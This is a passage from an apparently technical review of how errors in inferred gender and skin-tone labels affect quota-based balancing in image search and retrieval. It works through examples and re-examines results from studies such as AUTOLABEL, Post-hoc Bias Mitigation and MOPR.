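Balancing cannot backfire if the classifier is better than chance and equally accurate for both groups, as long as relevance is unrelated to group and error. Such a classifier overestimates the size of the minority, but never enough to make it look like the majority. Balancing backfires only when errors mostly go in one direction. For example, if women are 20% of the pool and the classifier correctly labels 95% of them, it must also label more than 39% of the men as women for balancing to backfire. If women are 40% of the pool,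 that threshold falls to 20%. Pools that are closer to balanced are therefore at greater risk.

The share c can be found before selection by counting labels. If 60% of the results for a job are labelled "woman" but most of the images show men, equal quotas will probably do harm. However, c alone is not enough to tell whether women are the minority. The same 60% could come from accurate labels on a pool with a female majority, in which case equal quotas would correct a real imbalance. A small random sample with human labels is usually enough to distinguish the two cases.

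In many tests, classifiers make the opposite error and label women as men. In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) tested three gender classifiers on faces from the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1. They used 600 images for each gender, generated from neutral prompts that named only a race and a gender. The table combines the measured accuracies with the composition formula to show the true make-up that equal quotas would produce from two invented pools.

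| Classifier | Women labelled correctly | Men labelled correctly | Women in the set, from a pool with 20% women | Women in the set, from a pool with 80% women |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FairFace | 96.8% | 98.9% | 48% | 56% |
| InsightFace | 80.9% | 87.5% | 33% | 71% |
| DeepFace | 51.1% | 99.6% | 54% | 83% |

DeepFace does well on the pool with few women because it hardly ever labels a man "woman". On the pool with 80% women, it labels so many women "man" that 59% of the images get that label. Equal quotas then reduce the true share of men from 20% to 17%. If the pool were split evenly, the selected set would be 66% women.

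These results depend heavily on the images. With faces from the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5, DeepFace labelled 76.5% of women and all men correctly. Equal quotas would then reduce women's share of the second pool, but only from 80% to 74%. Facial expression also mattered. On the older generator's images, DeepFace recognised 68.7% of women when the prompt included "happy", but only 11.3% when it included "unhappy". The test counted a label as correct if it matched the gender in the prompt, so some errors may come from the generator. FairFace's high accuracy on the same neutral faces suggests that most of them matched their prompts.

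Errors can also depend on the occupation in the query. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) generated 60 images for each of 15 occupations, showing faceless or obscured figures without visible signs of gender. They used four vision-language models to classify each figure as male or female. All four labelled every firefighter male, but they also labelled 88% to 97% of hairdressers and 72% to 97% of babysitters male. Makeup artist was the only occupation that every model mostly labelled female.

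These images have no true gender, so the guesses are not errors in the usual sense. In a search for hairdressers, however, they would put pictures that show no recognisable man in places meant for men. When Marin-Llobet and colleagues asked only what the person was doing, three of the four models almost never mentioned gender. All four were small open-weight models, so larger current models may behave differently.

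The direction of errors matters for skin tone as well. For example, a pool of 1,000 people might include 160 with dark skin, and two classifiers might each label 900 of the 1,000 correctly. The first errs towards lighter tones and labels 96 dark-skinned and 36 fair-skinned people "dark". The second errs towards darker tones and labels 152 dark-skinned and 92 fair-skinned people "dark". With equal quotas for each label, the selected set is 40% dark-skinned with the first classifier and 32% with the second. The first gives the better balance, even though it misses more dark-skinned people, because a larger share of the people it labels "dark" have dark skin.

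Real errors don't always run in one direction. *TrueSkin* (2025) reports that most of the large multimodal models it tested recognised 40% to 50% of skin tones correctly on a six-tone scale, with a bias towards lighter tones. Yet one model, despite its overall bias towards lighter tones, also labelled many people with brown skin as "dark", so images of them could fill a quota meant for the darkest tone.

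### Proportional targets

The formula also applies to proportional representation, but the result depends on how the target is set. Jaenich, Moreo and Fabris (2025), in *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness*, describe the common practice of estimating group shares by counting inferred labels. A target set this way makes t equal to c, so the quota leaves women's average share unchanged, however inaccurate the labels are. This is the right outcome when relevance is unrelated to gender, because the most relevant images already match the pool on average.

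Basing a quota on a more accurate estimate of a group's share can make the resulting set less representative. Suppose a human-labelled sample shows that women make up 20% of the pool, and the quota therefore gives 20% of the places to images labelled "woman". The classifier that is 95% accurate puts this label on 23% of the pool, so the quota cuts the label's share from 23% to 20%, and the true share of women falls from 20% to about 17.6%. With the 70% classifier, which labels 38% of the pool "woman", the true share falls to about 15%. A proportional quota lowers the minority's share whenever the classifier overcounts the minority, and any imperfect classifier that is equally accurate for both groups will overcount it.

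Mehrotra and Celis describe a similar case with skin tone, in which they assume that relevance has a similar distribution in every group and that labels are less reliable for non-White people. They conclude that proportional quotas on these labels increase the disparity. By the formula, this happens if the quotas use the true shares and the classifier miscounts the groups. The disparity can then favor either group, because undercounting non-White people would over-represent them in the set. Quotas based on the labeled shares would cause no change on average.

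Teo and colleagues found that even a gender classifier with about 97% accuracy misestimated one group's share of an image generator's output by about 5% of the true share. Correcting the count for known error rates reduced the discrepancy to 0.6%. When selecting images, though, correcting the target without correcting the labels creates the problem described above, so a corrected target needs the adjusted quota from the equation for t.

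If the target is the make-up of a workforce, the quota usually has to raise the minority's share. In the 2013 figures for chief executives, women made up 28% of the workforce but only 10% of the images. A classifier with 95% accuracy for both groups would label 14% of those images "woman", and only about 68% of the images with that label would show women. If images labelled "woman" filled 28% of the balanced set, about 19% of the set would show women, roughly halfway between the original share and the target.

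### When relevance differs between groups

So far, we have assumed that the images at the top of each ranking have the same mix as the rest. This assumption often fails in practice, because quotas are most useful when one group tends to receive higher relevance scores. The composition formula still holds, but P and Q must then describe only the images selected under the quota, rather than all images with each label.

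In the earlier pool of 200 women and 800 men, the classifier is 95% accurate for both groups. Suppose that half of the men but only a tenth of the women have high relevance scores, and that ranking is random among the high-scoring images and among the rest. Equal quotas for a set of 100 take the top 50 images with each label.

Among the images labelled "woman", 20 images of men and 19 of women have high scores. All 39 enter the set, followed by 11 images with lower scores, of which about 10 show women. Women therefore fill only about 29 of these 50 places. The top 50 images labelled "man" show almost no women, so the whole set has about 29% women, compared with 42% when relevance was unrelated to gender. The share is lower because the mislabelled men now rank at the top, while the classifier and the pool are the same.

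Without the quota, the top 100 images in this example would include only about five women. The set chosen with the quota has 29% women, which is still far from equal representation but a large increase. When relevance differs by group, the right comparison is with the set that relevance alone would select.

If women had the higher scores instead, with the same proportions reversed, equal quotas would give about 51% women. Selecting by relevance alone would give 56%, so the quotas would have little to correct. The precision of the label "woman" therefore tends to be lowest in searches where women most need the quota.

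A large pool makes the problem worse. If every man had a higher relevance score than every woman, the 40 mislabelled men would take 40 of the 50 places for images labelled "woman". In a pool ten times as large, there would be 400 such men, and they would take all 50 places. Mehrotra and Celis use this kind of case to argue that error rates for whole groups are not enough for selection. Among images labelled "woman", one with a very high relevance score may be much more likely to show a man than one with a low score.

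Errors can also be related to relevance. For example, a hard hat may make a picture more relevant to "construction worker" and also make the classifier more likely to label a woman "man". The most typical pictures of women would then tend to be considered for the men's quota. Some would still enter the set, but the women's quota would be filled with less typical pictures.

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) uses an invented example about loans to show how much this kind of relationship can matter. A rich and a poor neighbourhood each have 100 applicants. In the rich one, 70 are from an advantaged group and 30 are from a disadvantaged group, and the poor one has the reverse. A classifier infers each applicant's group from their neighbourhood, so it is wrong for 30% of each group.

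If the bank approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, the true gap in approval rates is 40 percentage points, but the gap measured with inferred labels is 100. In another version, approval depends on both group and neighbourhood, and a true gap of 10 points appears as 46. The error rates are identical in both versions, so knowing them is not enough to predict the distortion. This example concerns measurement, but the same problem arises in selection by relevance, where the relevance score replaces the bank's decision.

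### When the pool runs out of a group

A group's share of the selected set is limited by its size in the pool. Cartier van Dissel and colleagues show that, in a ranking, a group that makes up a share p of the pool can fill at most p/x of a selection that takes a share x of the pool. For example, if 10 of 100 images show women and the set has 50 places, women can fill at most 20% of it.

With perfect labels, the shortage is obvious, since only 10 images are available to fill a quota of 25 women. A classifier with 70% accuracy can hide the shortage, because it labels 7 women and 27 men "woman", which is more than enough to fill the 25 places. If relevance is unrelated to gender, the finished set then contains about six women on average, four fewer than the pool could supply.

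A more accurate classifier would fail to fill the quota but could give a better result. At 95% accuracy, it labels about 14 images "woman". If the system takes all 14 and fills the other 36 places with the most relevant remaining images, the set includes nearly all 10 women in the pool. An unfilled quota is a useful sign that the pool has too few women, and filling it with mislabelled images would hide that shortage.

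Combinations of attributes often have no images at all. In the Occupations dataset, 35 jobs have no anti-stereotypical image of a dark-skinned person. For these jobs, every image that a classifier places in this category is an error, so the label's precision is zero. Only a larger pool or a less strict relevance requirement can add real examples.

A classifier may also label too few images as showing a group to balance the set, even when the pool contains enough. If every image in a pool had a 40% chance of showing a woman, a classifier that assigns the most likely group would label all of them "man", although two in five would show women. Mehrotra and Celis suggest that a shortage of labels may explain part of the results of a simulation in which they made information about race less reliable. At high noise levels, the number of candidates labelled Black fell below half the number of places.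 Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2022) likewise found in *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes* that ranking methods relying on each item's most likely group could fall well short of equal representation.

### Gender and skin tone together

A gender quota can come close to its target while benefiting some women much less than others. In an invented example, a pool contains 600 light-skinned men, 100 dark-skinned men, 250 light-skinned women and 50 dark-skinned women. The classifier labels 1% of the light-skinned men, 10% of the dark-skinned men, 96% of the light-skinned women and 64% of the dark-skinned women as "woman". Its overall accuracy is 95.6%.

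Of the 288 images labelled "woman", 240 show light-skinned women, 32 show dark-skinned women and 16 show men. A set of 100 takes 50 of these 288 images and 50 of the 712 labelled "man". If relevance is unrelated to group and classification error, the average results are as follows.

| Group | Number per 100 in the pool | Selected with perfect labels | Selected with inferred labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
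| Light-skinned men | 60 | 42.9 | 42.8 |
| Dark-skinned men | 10 | 7.1 | 8.1 |
| Light-skinned women | 25 | 41.7 | 42.4 |
| Dark-skinned women | 5 | 8.3 | 6.8 |

Women make up 49.2% of the selected set, so a check on gender alone would reveal almost no imbalance. Light-skinned women receive slightly more places than they would with perfect labels. Dark-skinned women rise from 5 to about 6.8, instead of the 8.3 they would reach with perfect labels, so they receive only a little more than half of the intended increase.

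The composition formula extends to any subgroup. If the subgroup makes up a share g of the pool and the classifier labels a share r of it "woman", the subgroup's share of the set changes by

$$g\,\frac{(t-c)(r-c)}{c(1-c)}.$$

When the quota gives the label "woman" a larger share of places than it has in the pool, a subgroup gains only if the classifier labels its members "woman" more often than it does people in the pool as a whole (r > c). The dark-skinned women in the example gain because their rate of 64% is well above the pool's 28.8%.

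Some measured rates are much lower. Doh and colleagues found that DeepFace classified only 32.5% of the Black women in neutral images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 as women. With this rate in the invented pool and the other rates unchanged, the number of dark-skinned women would rise only from 5 to 5.3. InsightFace's rate was 9.5% for Black women generated from prompts containing the word "unhappy". With that rate, a quota meant to help women would reduce the number of dark-skinned women from 5 to about 4. The 9.5% rate comes from exaggerated expressions and is unlikely to apply to a whole pool. FairFace correctly classified at least 95.5% of the neutral women's faces in every racial group, so such large gaps are avoidable.

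Separate quotas for the four combinations of gender and skin tone would help dark-skinned women much more. If each combination had 25 places and the skin-tone labels were perfect, the set would contain about 23 dark-skinned women with the original gender labels. If the skin-tone classifier mislabelled 5% of people in every group, independently of the gender errors, the number would fall to about 18. Most of the lost places would go to light-skinned women labelled "dark", because light-skinned women outnumber dark-skinned women five to one.

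## Quotas on image search results: two experiments with the same pictures

Two studies applied equal quotas to inferred gender labels on the Occupations dataset, which consists of Google image results from December 2019 for 96 jobs. The quotas barely changed the balance between women and men in the first study, but removed between two thirds and almost nine tenths of the imbalance in the second. Both studies checked the results against perceived labels. Classifier accuracy probably explains most of the difference, but the studies also scored and counted the images differently.

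### AUTOLABEL on the Occupations dataset

Celis and Keswani tested quotas based on inferred labels to compare them with their own method, which uses example images instead of labels. For each job, they selected 50 images from the whole dataset, not just from that job's search results. They scored relevance by how closely an image resembled ten reference pictures of the job, so a picture of a pharmacist could be selected for "doctor".

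An existing face classifier assigned the gender labels and had an error rate of 30% on this dataset. AUTOLABEL took half of the images in each set from each label.

A second version, AUTOLABEL-RWD, replaces the quota with a reward for variety. It adapts a scoring function by Lin and Bilmes, which adds up the relevance of the chosen images plus a bonus, the sum of the square roots of each group's total relevance. Because a square root grows ever more slowly, each additional image from the same group adds less to the bonus. If every image has a relevance of 1, the fifth image from a group adds 0.24 to the bonus and the 26th adds 0.10.

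The table gives the averages over all jobs. The standard deviation shows how much the anti-stereotypical share varied from job to job.

| Selection | Anti-stereotypical images | Standard deviation | Dark-skinned people |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Google's top 50 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Relevance alone | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| AUTOLABEL | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| AUTOLABEL-RWD | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.13 |

AUTOLABEL's share is six percentage points higher than Google's, but five of those points come from the relevance score, which differs from Google's ranking. The quota added only one point. It also made the shares for different jobs somewhat more alike. The root-mean-square distance from an even split, which reflects both the average and the spread, fell from 0.25 with relevance alone to 0.22 with the quota.

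A 30% error rate is enough to explain such a small gain. If 35% of the people in a pool are anti-stereotypical and the classifier labels 70% of each gender correctly, the composition formula from the previous section predicts that equal quotas will raise their share to about 37%. This is only a rough check, because Celis and Keswani report one overall error rate, and the classifier may have made more errors on one gender.

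### Did the quotas increase the bias?

Celis and Keswani write that errors in pre-trained classifiers "can often exacerbate the bias" of a selected set, and they cite the Occupations results as evidence. But the average anti-stereotypical share under AUTOLABEL was no lower than under relevance alone or in Google's results. On average, AUTOLABEL failed to correct the imbalance but did not increase it.

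The average doesn't show whether some jobs became less balanced, and the paper has no table of AUTOLABEL's results for individual jobs. The smaller standard deviation suggests that the most lopsided sets generally improved, but some sets could still have gotten worse.

The appendix also combines gender with skin tone. Dark-skinned people whose gender went against the job's stereotype made up 5% of Google's results, 6% of the AUTOLABEL sets and 5% of the AUTOLABEL-RWD sets. Dark-skinned people whose gender matched the stereotype made up 11%, 9% and 8%. The relevance score may have caused this second group's decline, because selecting by relevance alone already produced fewer dark-skinned people than Google did. The appendix has no combined figures for relevance alone, so this can't be checked.

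AUTOLABEL-RWD came closest to a real deterioration, on the CelebA photographs of celebrities, where its average anti-stereotypical share was 0.07, compared with 0.08 for relevance alone. The difference is tiny, and the formula in the appendix raises doubts about what the method rewarded. In Celis and Keswani's notation a lower score means a more relevant image, and the algorithm adds whichever image keeps the total lowest. The square root then works in the wrong direction, because minimising the total favours a single group. With four images that each score 1, the square-root part equals 2 if all four come from one group and about 2.83 if two come from each of two groups.

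The scores for CelebA are also negative, and a negative number has no real square root, so the code must have differed from the printed formula. Until someone checks the code, the results for AUTOLABEL-RWD are weak evidence about rewards for variety in general.

### A perfect balance on CelebA

AUTOLABEL appeared to do far better on CelebA, where the gender classifier was 95% accurate. The queries were 37 facial attributes, and a separate model estimated how likely each photograph was to show the attribute. AUTOLABEL raised the average share of anti-stereotypical images, meaning those of the gender that has the attribute less often, from 0.08 to 0.50. The standard deviation was zero, so every set contained exactly 25 women and 25 men.

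According to the appendix, the evaluation of AUTOLABEL used true gender labels, but that would make an exact balance for every query almost impossible. Suppose each of the 50 inferred labels in a set has an independent 5% chance of being wrong. The errors in the two halves would cancel exactly in about 27% of sets, and the chance of this happening for all 37 queries is far below one in a billion.

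The result is even less plausible for some queries, such as the one for moustaches. All the CelebA images with a moustache show men, so the photographs labelled "female" with the highest moustache scores would probably include many mislabelled men, who would fill places meant for women.

The most likely explanation is that the count for CelebA used the inferred labels, which give an even split by design, or the selection may have used the dataset's own labels. The Occupations figures don't have this problem, because a count based on inferred labels would have given 0.50 there too.

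The 0.50 therefore doesn't show what a 95% accurate classifier can achieve. If 8% of the people in the pool are anti-stereotypical and the classifier's errors are unrelated to relevance, the composition formula predicts that equal quotas would raise the anti-stereotypical share to about 31%, which would still be a large improvement.

Balancing the images also made the results less relevant. The share of selected images that had the requested attribute fell from 93% when images were selected by relevance alone to 80% with AUTOLABEL. In a set of 50, six or seven more images didn't match the query.

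A few unsuitable queries could account for much of this loss. Women make up 100% of the CelebA images with heavy makeup and 0% of those with a moustache, a goatee, sideburns, a five o'clock shadow or a bald head, to the nearest percentage point. If the quota filled half of each of these six sets with people who lack the attribute, the average over 37 queries would fall by seven or eight points.

For "smiling", by contrast, the dataset has plenty of suitable images to fill a quota. The 50 highest-scoring photographs all showed women, although men account for about a third of its smiling people. The results support the conclusion that equal representation is a poor target for attributes that almost always belong to one gender. This is narrower than the conclusion Celis and Keswani draw from the overall loss, that hard constraints aren't ideal.

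On the Occupations dataset, AUTOLABEL caused no measurable loss of relevance. The average similarity to the reference pictures was 0.47 with and without the quota. But the quota also changed the balance very little.

### How Post-hoc Bias Mitigation works

*Mitigating Test-Time Bias for Fair Image Retrieval* begins by explaining why it uses a quota. Earlier methods tried to remove gender information from the vectors that CLIP uses to match images with text. On the 2013 Google images, one of these methods almost eliminated the link between an image's gender label and its relevance score. Yet most of the selected sets still had a bias of around 0.4. This was about the same as the pool's bias, as expected when relevance is unrelated to gender.

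The paper's own method, Post-hoc Bias Mitigation (PBM), leaves CLIP unchanged and balances the images after CLIP has scored them. Its general version has three inferred labels: "male", "female" and "not applicable". The third is for images such as cartoons, or people whose face or body is covered. PBM then builds the set as follows:

1. Find the most relevant remaining image with each of the three labels.
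2. Average the relevance scores of the "male" and "female" images.
3. If this average is higher than the score of the "not applicable" image, add the pair. Otherwise, add the "not applicable" image alone.
4. Repeat until the set is full.

For example, the remaining images might score 0.94 and 0.86 for those labelled "male", 0.90 and 0.80 for "female", and 0.89 and 0.82 for "not applicable". The top "male" and "female" images average 0.92, which is higher than 0.89, so both enter the set. The next "male" and "female" pair averages only 0.83, so the "not applicable" image with 0.89 enters first. The pair then enters because its average is higher than the remaining image's 0.82. The set now has two images labelled "male", two labelled "female" and one labelled "not applicable".

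PBM therefore requires equal numbers of "male" and "female" labels but doesn't fix that number. The third label also adds a source of error, because a woman whom the classifier labels "not applicable" can enter the set without a man to match her. Several such errors affecting the same gender would unbalance the set even if every "male" and "female" label were correct.

The paper tests three sources of inferred labels. The first is a small classifier trained to predict gender from CLIP image embeddings, using annotated photographs from MS-COCO, a large collection of captioned everyday scenes. Its F1 score for gender, which combines precision with the share of each group found, was 92.8%.

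The other two sources need no additional training. One compares each image with the words "Man", "Woman" and "Unknown Gender". The second adds a gender to the query. For "nurse", it compares the image with "Male nurse", "Female nurse" and plain "nurse". If plain "nurse" fits best, the label is "not applicable". For skin tone, the prompts use "Fair-skinned" and "Dark-skinned" in the same way.

### What PBM changed

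The paper measures imbalance with AbsBias@K, where K is the number of images selected. If $M_c$ and $W_c$ are the numbers of selected images that show men and women for query c, according to the perceived labels, then

$$\text{AbsBias@}K = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\frac{|M_c - W_c|}{K},$$

where C is the set of queries. A set of 100 images with 60 men, 24 women and 16 people without a gender label has a bias of 0.36. The absolute value prevents a surplus of men for one job from cancelling a surplus of women for another. For skin tone, the same formula compares fair-skinned with dark-skinned people.

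The relevance measure is Recall@100, the share of a job's own Google images that appear in the selected set of 100. The pool contains the images for all 96 jobs, so CLIP has to separate pictures of nurses, for example, from pictures of doctors and people in other jobs. The table shows the results on the Occupations dataset, with separate selections for gender and skin tone.

| Labels used for balancing | Gender bias | Recall, gender selection | Skin-tone bias | Recall, skin-tone selection |
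|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (CLIP alone) | 0.357 | 46.2% | 0.500 | 46.2% |
| Trained classifier | 0.117 | 42.1% | 0.096 | 37.9% |
| General words, such as "Man" | 0.115 | 42.1% | 0.313 | 40.2% |
| Prompts containing the job | 0.044 | 42.5% | 0.257 | 36.0% |
| Perceived labels | 0.000 | 42.4% | 0.000 | 41.3% |

The job prompts were a better source of gender labels than the trained classifier, but a worse source of skin-tone labels. The average difference between the numbers of women and men fell from about 36 images in 100 to 4 with the job prompts and 12 with the trained classifier. For skin tone, the difference fell from 50 images to 26 with the job prompts and about 10 with the trained classifier.

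The job prompts may have worked well for gender because they describe the pictures more precisely than single words do. They may also have produced a different number of "not applicable" images. The paper doesn't report how many images of each kind the sets contained, so the bias figures alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

The zero in the last row is a check that the algorithm works, since balancing on the labels used in the evaluation must give an even result. A set with 10 fair-skinned people, 10 dark-skinned people and 80 images without a skin-tone label would also have a bias of zero, so the zero doesn't mean that half of the people selected had dark skin. The dataset contains five times as many images of fair-skinned people as of dark-skinned people, so the number in each group matters as much as the difference between them.

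The 2013 images offer a simpler test because each has a perceived label of male or female. Over 45 jobs, CLIP alone had a bias of 0.623, which means the more common perceived gender made up 81% of the results on average. PBM reduced the bias to 0.140 with the trained classifier and 0.056 with job prompts, or majorities of 57% and 53%. The method therefore reduces bias even when the evaluation has no neutral group.

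On the 2019 images, PBM also left less gender bias than methods that altered the embeddings. The best of those methods had a bias of 0.254 and a recall of 42.2%, while a method that used the classifier's probabilities had a bias of 0.262.

### The relevance lost

Balancing on gender reduced recall by about four percentage points, whether the labels were inferred or perceived, so the balance constraint seems to have caused nearly all of this loss and classification errors very little. Balancing on skin tone reduced recall by about five points with perceived labels, eight with the trained classifier and ten with the job prompts. The job prompts gave a less even set and less relevant images than the perceived labels did.

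Part of the loss in recall is unavoidable. If Google's 100 images for a job show 70 men and 30 women, an evenly split set of 100 can contain at most 80 of them. The other 20 must come from elsewhere in the pool, and they count as mistakes even if they are good pictures of women doing that job. Recall therefore depends partly on how closely a set matches the skewed results that the quota is meant to correct.

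The loss can be much greater at the very top of a ranking. The paper also reports tests of PBM on MS-COCO and Flickr30K, another collection of captioned photographs, after gendered words in the captions were replaced with neutral ones. The task was to find each caption's photograph. On a test set of 1,000 MS-COCO images, CLIP ranked the right photograph first for 48.2% of the captions, and PBM reduced this to 37.3%. On Flickr30K the figure fell from 67.2% to 41.2%.

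Within the top ten, the losses were only about three points and one point. A pair of images can't fit into a single place, so when K is odd, the basic version of PBM takes the extra image from a randomly chosen gender. If the right photograph shows a woman, it may lose first place because the algorithm picked "male". A quota over ten or more places has room for the most relevant images of both groups.

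A variant of PBM also lets users apply the constraint only part of the time. Each step adds an image chosen for balance with a probability the user specifies, and otherwise adds the most relevant remaining image. Raising that probability makes the set more even and usually lowers recall.

### Why the two studies reached different results

The table compares the gender experiments on the 2019 images.

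| | Celis and Keswani | *Mitigating Test-Time Bias for Fair Image Retrieval* |
|---|---|---|
| Images selected per job | 50 | 100 |
| Relevance score | Similarity to ten reference pictures | CLIP's match with the name of the job |
| Source of labels | Existing face classifier | Classifier on CLIP embeddings, or CLIP prompts |
| Inferred groups | Male, female | Male, female, not applicable |
| Measure | Share of anti-stereotypical images | Difference between the genders as a share of all images |
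| Without a quota | 0.35 | 0.357 |
| With a quota | 0.36 | 0.117 or 0.044 |

The two values without a quota are almost equal by coincidence. A higher number is usually better in the first column and always worse in the second.

Label accuracy alone could explain the contrast. In the 2013 images that CLIP selected, the smaller group made up about 19% on average. If a classifier labeled 70% of each gender correctly, the composition formula predicts that equal quotas would reduce the bias only from 0.62 to about 0.56. At 96% accuracy, the bias would fall to about 0.14, which is what PBM achieved with its trained classifier. The calculation assumes that every job has the average imbalance, so it doesn't establish the classifier's true accuracy.

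The treatment of images without a clear gender probably also contributed. About 39% of the images in the dataset have no perceived gender label. AUTOLABEL has only two groups, so any such image it considers must take a place meant for a man or a woman. PBM can put these images in a third group instead.

The two measures also handle images without labels differently. In Celis and Keswani's breakdown by gender and skin tone, the four shares add up to 1, which implies that the breakdown leaves these images out. AbsBias keeps them in the denominator, which makes a set look more balanced. If 48 images in a set of 100 show men, 13 show women and 39 have no gender label, the bias is 0.35, although men outnumber women by almost four to one among the labeled images.

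This difference in counting is unlikely to explain the whole contrast. An average anti-stereotypical share of 0.36 means that the counts for the two genders differ by an average of at least 28% of the labelled images. PBM's trained classifier left a difference of about 12 images in 100. That would equal 28% of the labelled images if only 42 of the 100 had a gender label, but 61% of the whole dataset has one. The share in the selected sets may be different, but it would have to be much lower than 61% to explain the whole contrast.

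The results still don't allow an exact comparison of AUTOLABEL and PBM. A set that is 70% women for a male-dominated job raises the average anti-stereotypical share, which can exceed 0.5, but AbsBias counts that set as unbalanced. Similarity to ten reference pictures and recall of Google's results also measure different kinds of relevance. A fair test would give both procedures the same relevance scores and run each with both classifiers.

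Two later papers use measures that are harder still to compare. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) changes the embeddings instead of setting quotas, and measures retrieval on Flickr30K with Skew@100. This compares each group's share of the top 100 images with its share of the dataset:

$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\max_a\left|\log\frac{\hat{p}_a}{p_a}\right|$$

Here T is the set of queries, $\hat{p}_a$ is the share of group a among the selected images and $p_a$ is its share of the dataset. If women make up 35% of both and every image has a label, the skew is zero because it measures departure from proportional representation, but AbsBias is 0.30 because it measures departure from equal representation.

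*MASS* (2025), a method for matching images with text, also works without quotas. In searches of MS-COCO with gender-neutral captions, it found the right images more often than the methods it was compared with, and its gender bias was close to the lowest among the methods not designed to reduce bias. Neither paper tests what happens when a quota relies on wrong labels.

### Balancing several attributes

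PBM balances one attribute at a time, so a set with equal numbers of women and men can still contain very few people of some races. Oesterling, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Group Proportional Representation in Retrieval*, propose a measure that covers many groups at once. It starts with a family of functions $\mathcal{C}$, each of which gives every image a number according to its labels. For a selected set R of k images and a reference population Q, the measure is the largest gap between the two averages:

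$$\text{MPR} = \sup_{c \in \mathcal{C}}\left|\frac{1}{k}\sum_{x \in R}c(x) - \mathbb{E}_Q[c(X)]\right|$$

One function might give 1 to every image of a Black woman and −1 to every other image. If Black women make up 10% of the reference population and 4% of the selected set, the averages are −0.80 and −0.92, and the gap is 0.12. The measure is the largest such gap across all functions in the family.

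The accompanying algorithm, MOPR, looks for the most relevant set whose worst gap stays below a chosen limit. It first selects images by relevance alone, then searches for the function with the largest gap. If that gap exceeds the limit, MOPR adds a constraint on that function and selects again. It repeats these steps until every gap is within the limit or it reaches a maximum number of rounds. This way, it doesn't need to list every combination of attributes in advance.

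Oesterling and colleagues tested MOPR on the UTKFace photographs, using the dataset's own labels for gender and race. They selected 50 images for each of ten occupations, aiming for equal representation. The table gives each group's average percentage of the selected set. An even set would have 10% in every cell.

| | White | Black | Asian | Indian | Other |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Men, relevance alone | 21.2 | 13.2 | 10.8 | 21.2 | 1.4 |
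| Women, relevance alone | 17.2 | 6.6 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Men, MOPR | 7.8 | 10.2 | 13.0 | 11.8 | 7.2 |
| Women, MOPR | 12.2 | 9.8 | 7.0 | 8.2 | 12.8 |

With MOPR, women and men each made up exactly half of every set, and each racial category made up exactly a fifth. The combinations of gender and race were much more even than before but still unequal, with almost twice as many Asian men as Asian women. This happened because the test used linear functions, which add one number for a person's gender and another for their race. Such functions can detect a shortage of women or of Asian people, but not a shortage of Asian women when the totals for women and for Asian people are both correct. Decision trees can detect specific combinations, and Oesterling and colleagues report broadly similar results with them.

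The balanced sets kept about 90% of the average similarity to the query, compared with 94% for PBM, which evened out gender but not race. But UTKFace contains pictures of faces, not of people at work, so this similarity is a poor measure of whether the pictures would be useful results for "programmer" or "nurse".

The tests on CelebA and the 2013 occupation images relied partly on inferred labels because neither collection has race labels. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the CLIP embeddings of FairFace images to predict race and age. MOPR brought the worst gap close to zero on UTKFace, but not on these two collections. Oesterling and colleagues suggest that the predicted labels may be the reason.

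Classification errors alone don't explain this, because the measure appears to count the same predicted labels that MOPR uses for selection. The algorithm could then reach a gap of zero even if many of the labels were wrong, as long as the pool had enough images with each label. A gap of zero on these collections therefore wouldn't prove that the people in the set were balanced. A shortage of images with some labels is another possible cause of the gap.

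On, Schieber and Basu Roy (2026) return to exact quotas in *Multi-Attribute Group Fairness in k-NN Queries on Vector Databases*. Their system finds the images closest to a query while meeting separate quotas for several attributes, such as gender, race and age. When quotas cover only one attribute, it takes the closest images from each group, as AUTOLABEL does.

With two attributes, such as gender and race, the system treats each image as a link between one gender and one race. It chooses the links with the smallest total distance that give every gender and race its required number of images. This problem has a fast exact solution. With three or more attributes, even deciding whether a suitable set exists is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. For these, the system uses a general optimisation program, which is exact but slower.

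In tests on FairFace, the system met the quotas for every query, while two simpler approaches met them for about 40% and 20% of queries. On and colleagues tested only queries for which a suitable set existed. They also treated the group labels stored with each image as correct, so success meant that the stored labels met the quotas.

When labels are inferred, each additional attribute adds errors. If a classifier is 95% accurate for each of three attributes and its errors are independent, all three labels are correct for only about 86% of the images.

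## Ranked lists in which inferred labels left some groups worse off

The measures in the previous section count an image the same whether it comes first or fiftieth. But most search results are ranked, and people look mainly at the top. *Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation* (Sapiezynski, Zeng and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate that the first Google result receives about 30% of all clicks and the first page about 90%. A set of 25 women and 25 men can therefore show users mostly men if the women fill the last 25 places.

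The effect of a list's order depends on how quickly viewers' attention falls as they move down it. Sapiezynski and colleagues collected 672 lists of 100 profiles from a dating service and used the tool Face++ to infer race from the profile pictures. White profiles made up 48% of the profiles shown but came first in 54% of the lists. Black profiles were over-represented in the other high places. Most lists passed the fairness test under every assumption about attention. Among the rest, more lists disadvantaged Black users if attention was concentrated at the very top, but more favoured them if people viewed 30% to 45% of the results on average.

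### Measures for a ranked list

Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021), in *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, used three measures of fairness to test what happens when a re-ranking algorithm relies on inferred labels.

Skew is a group's share of the top k places divided by its share of the population. A value of 1 means proportional representation, and a value below 1 means the group has too few places. This is a plain ratio, unlike the logarithmic Skew@100 in the previous section.

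NDKL, short for normalised discounted Kullback–Leibler divergence, combines all groups and all positions in one number:

$$\text{NDKL} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\log_2(i+1)}\sum_g D_i(g)\log_2\frac{D_i(g)}{D(g)}$$

Here $D_i(g)$ is the share of group g in the first i places, $D(g)$ is its target share, and Z is the sum of the weights $1/\log_2(i+1)$. The inner sum is zero when the first i places match the target. Mismatches near the top of the list count most.

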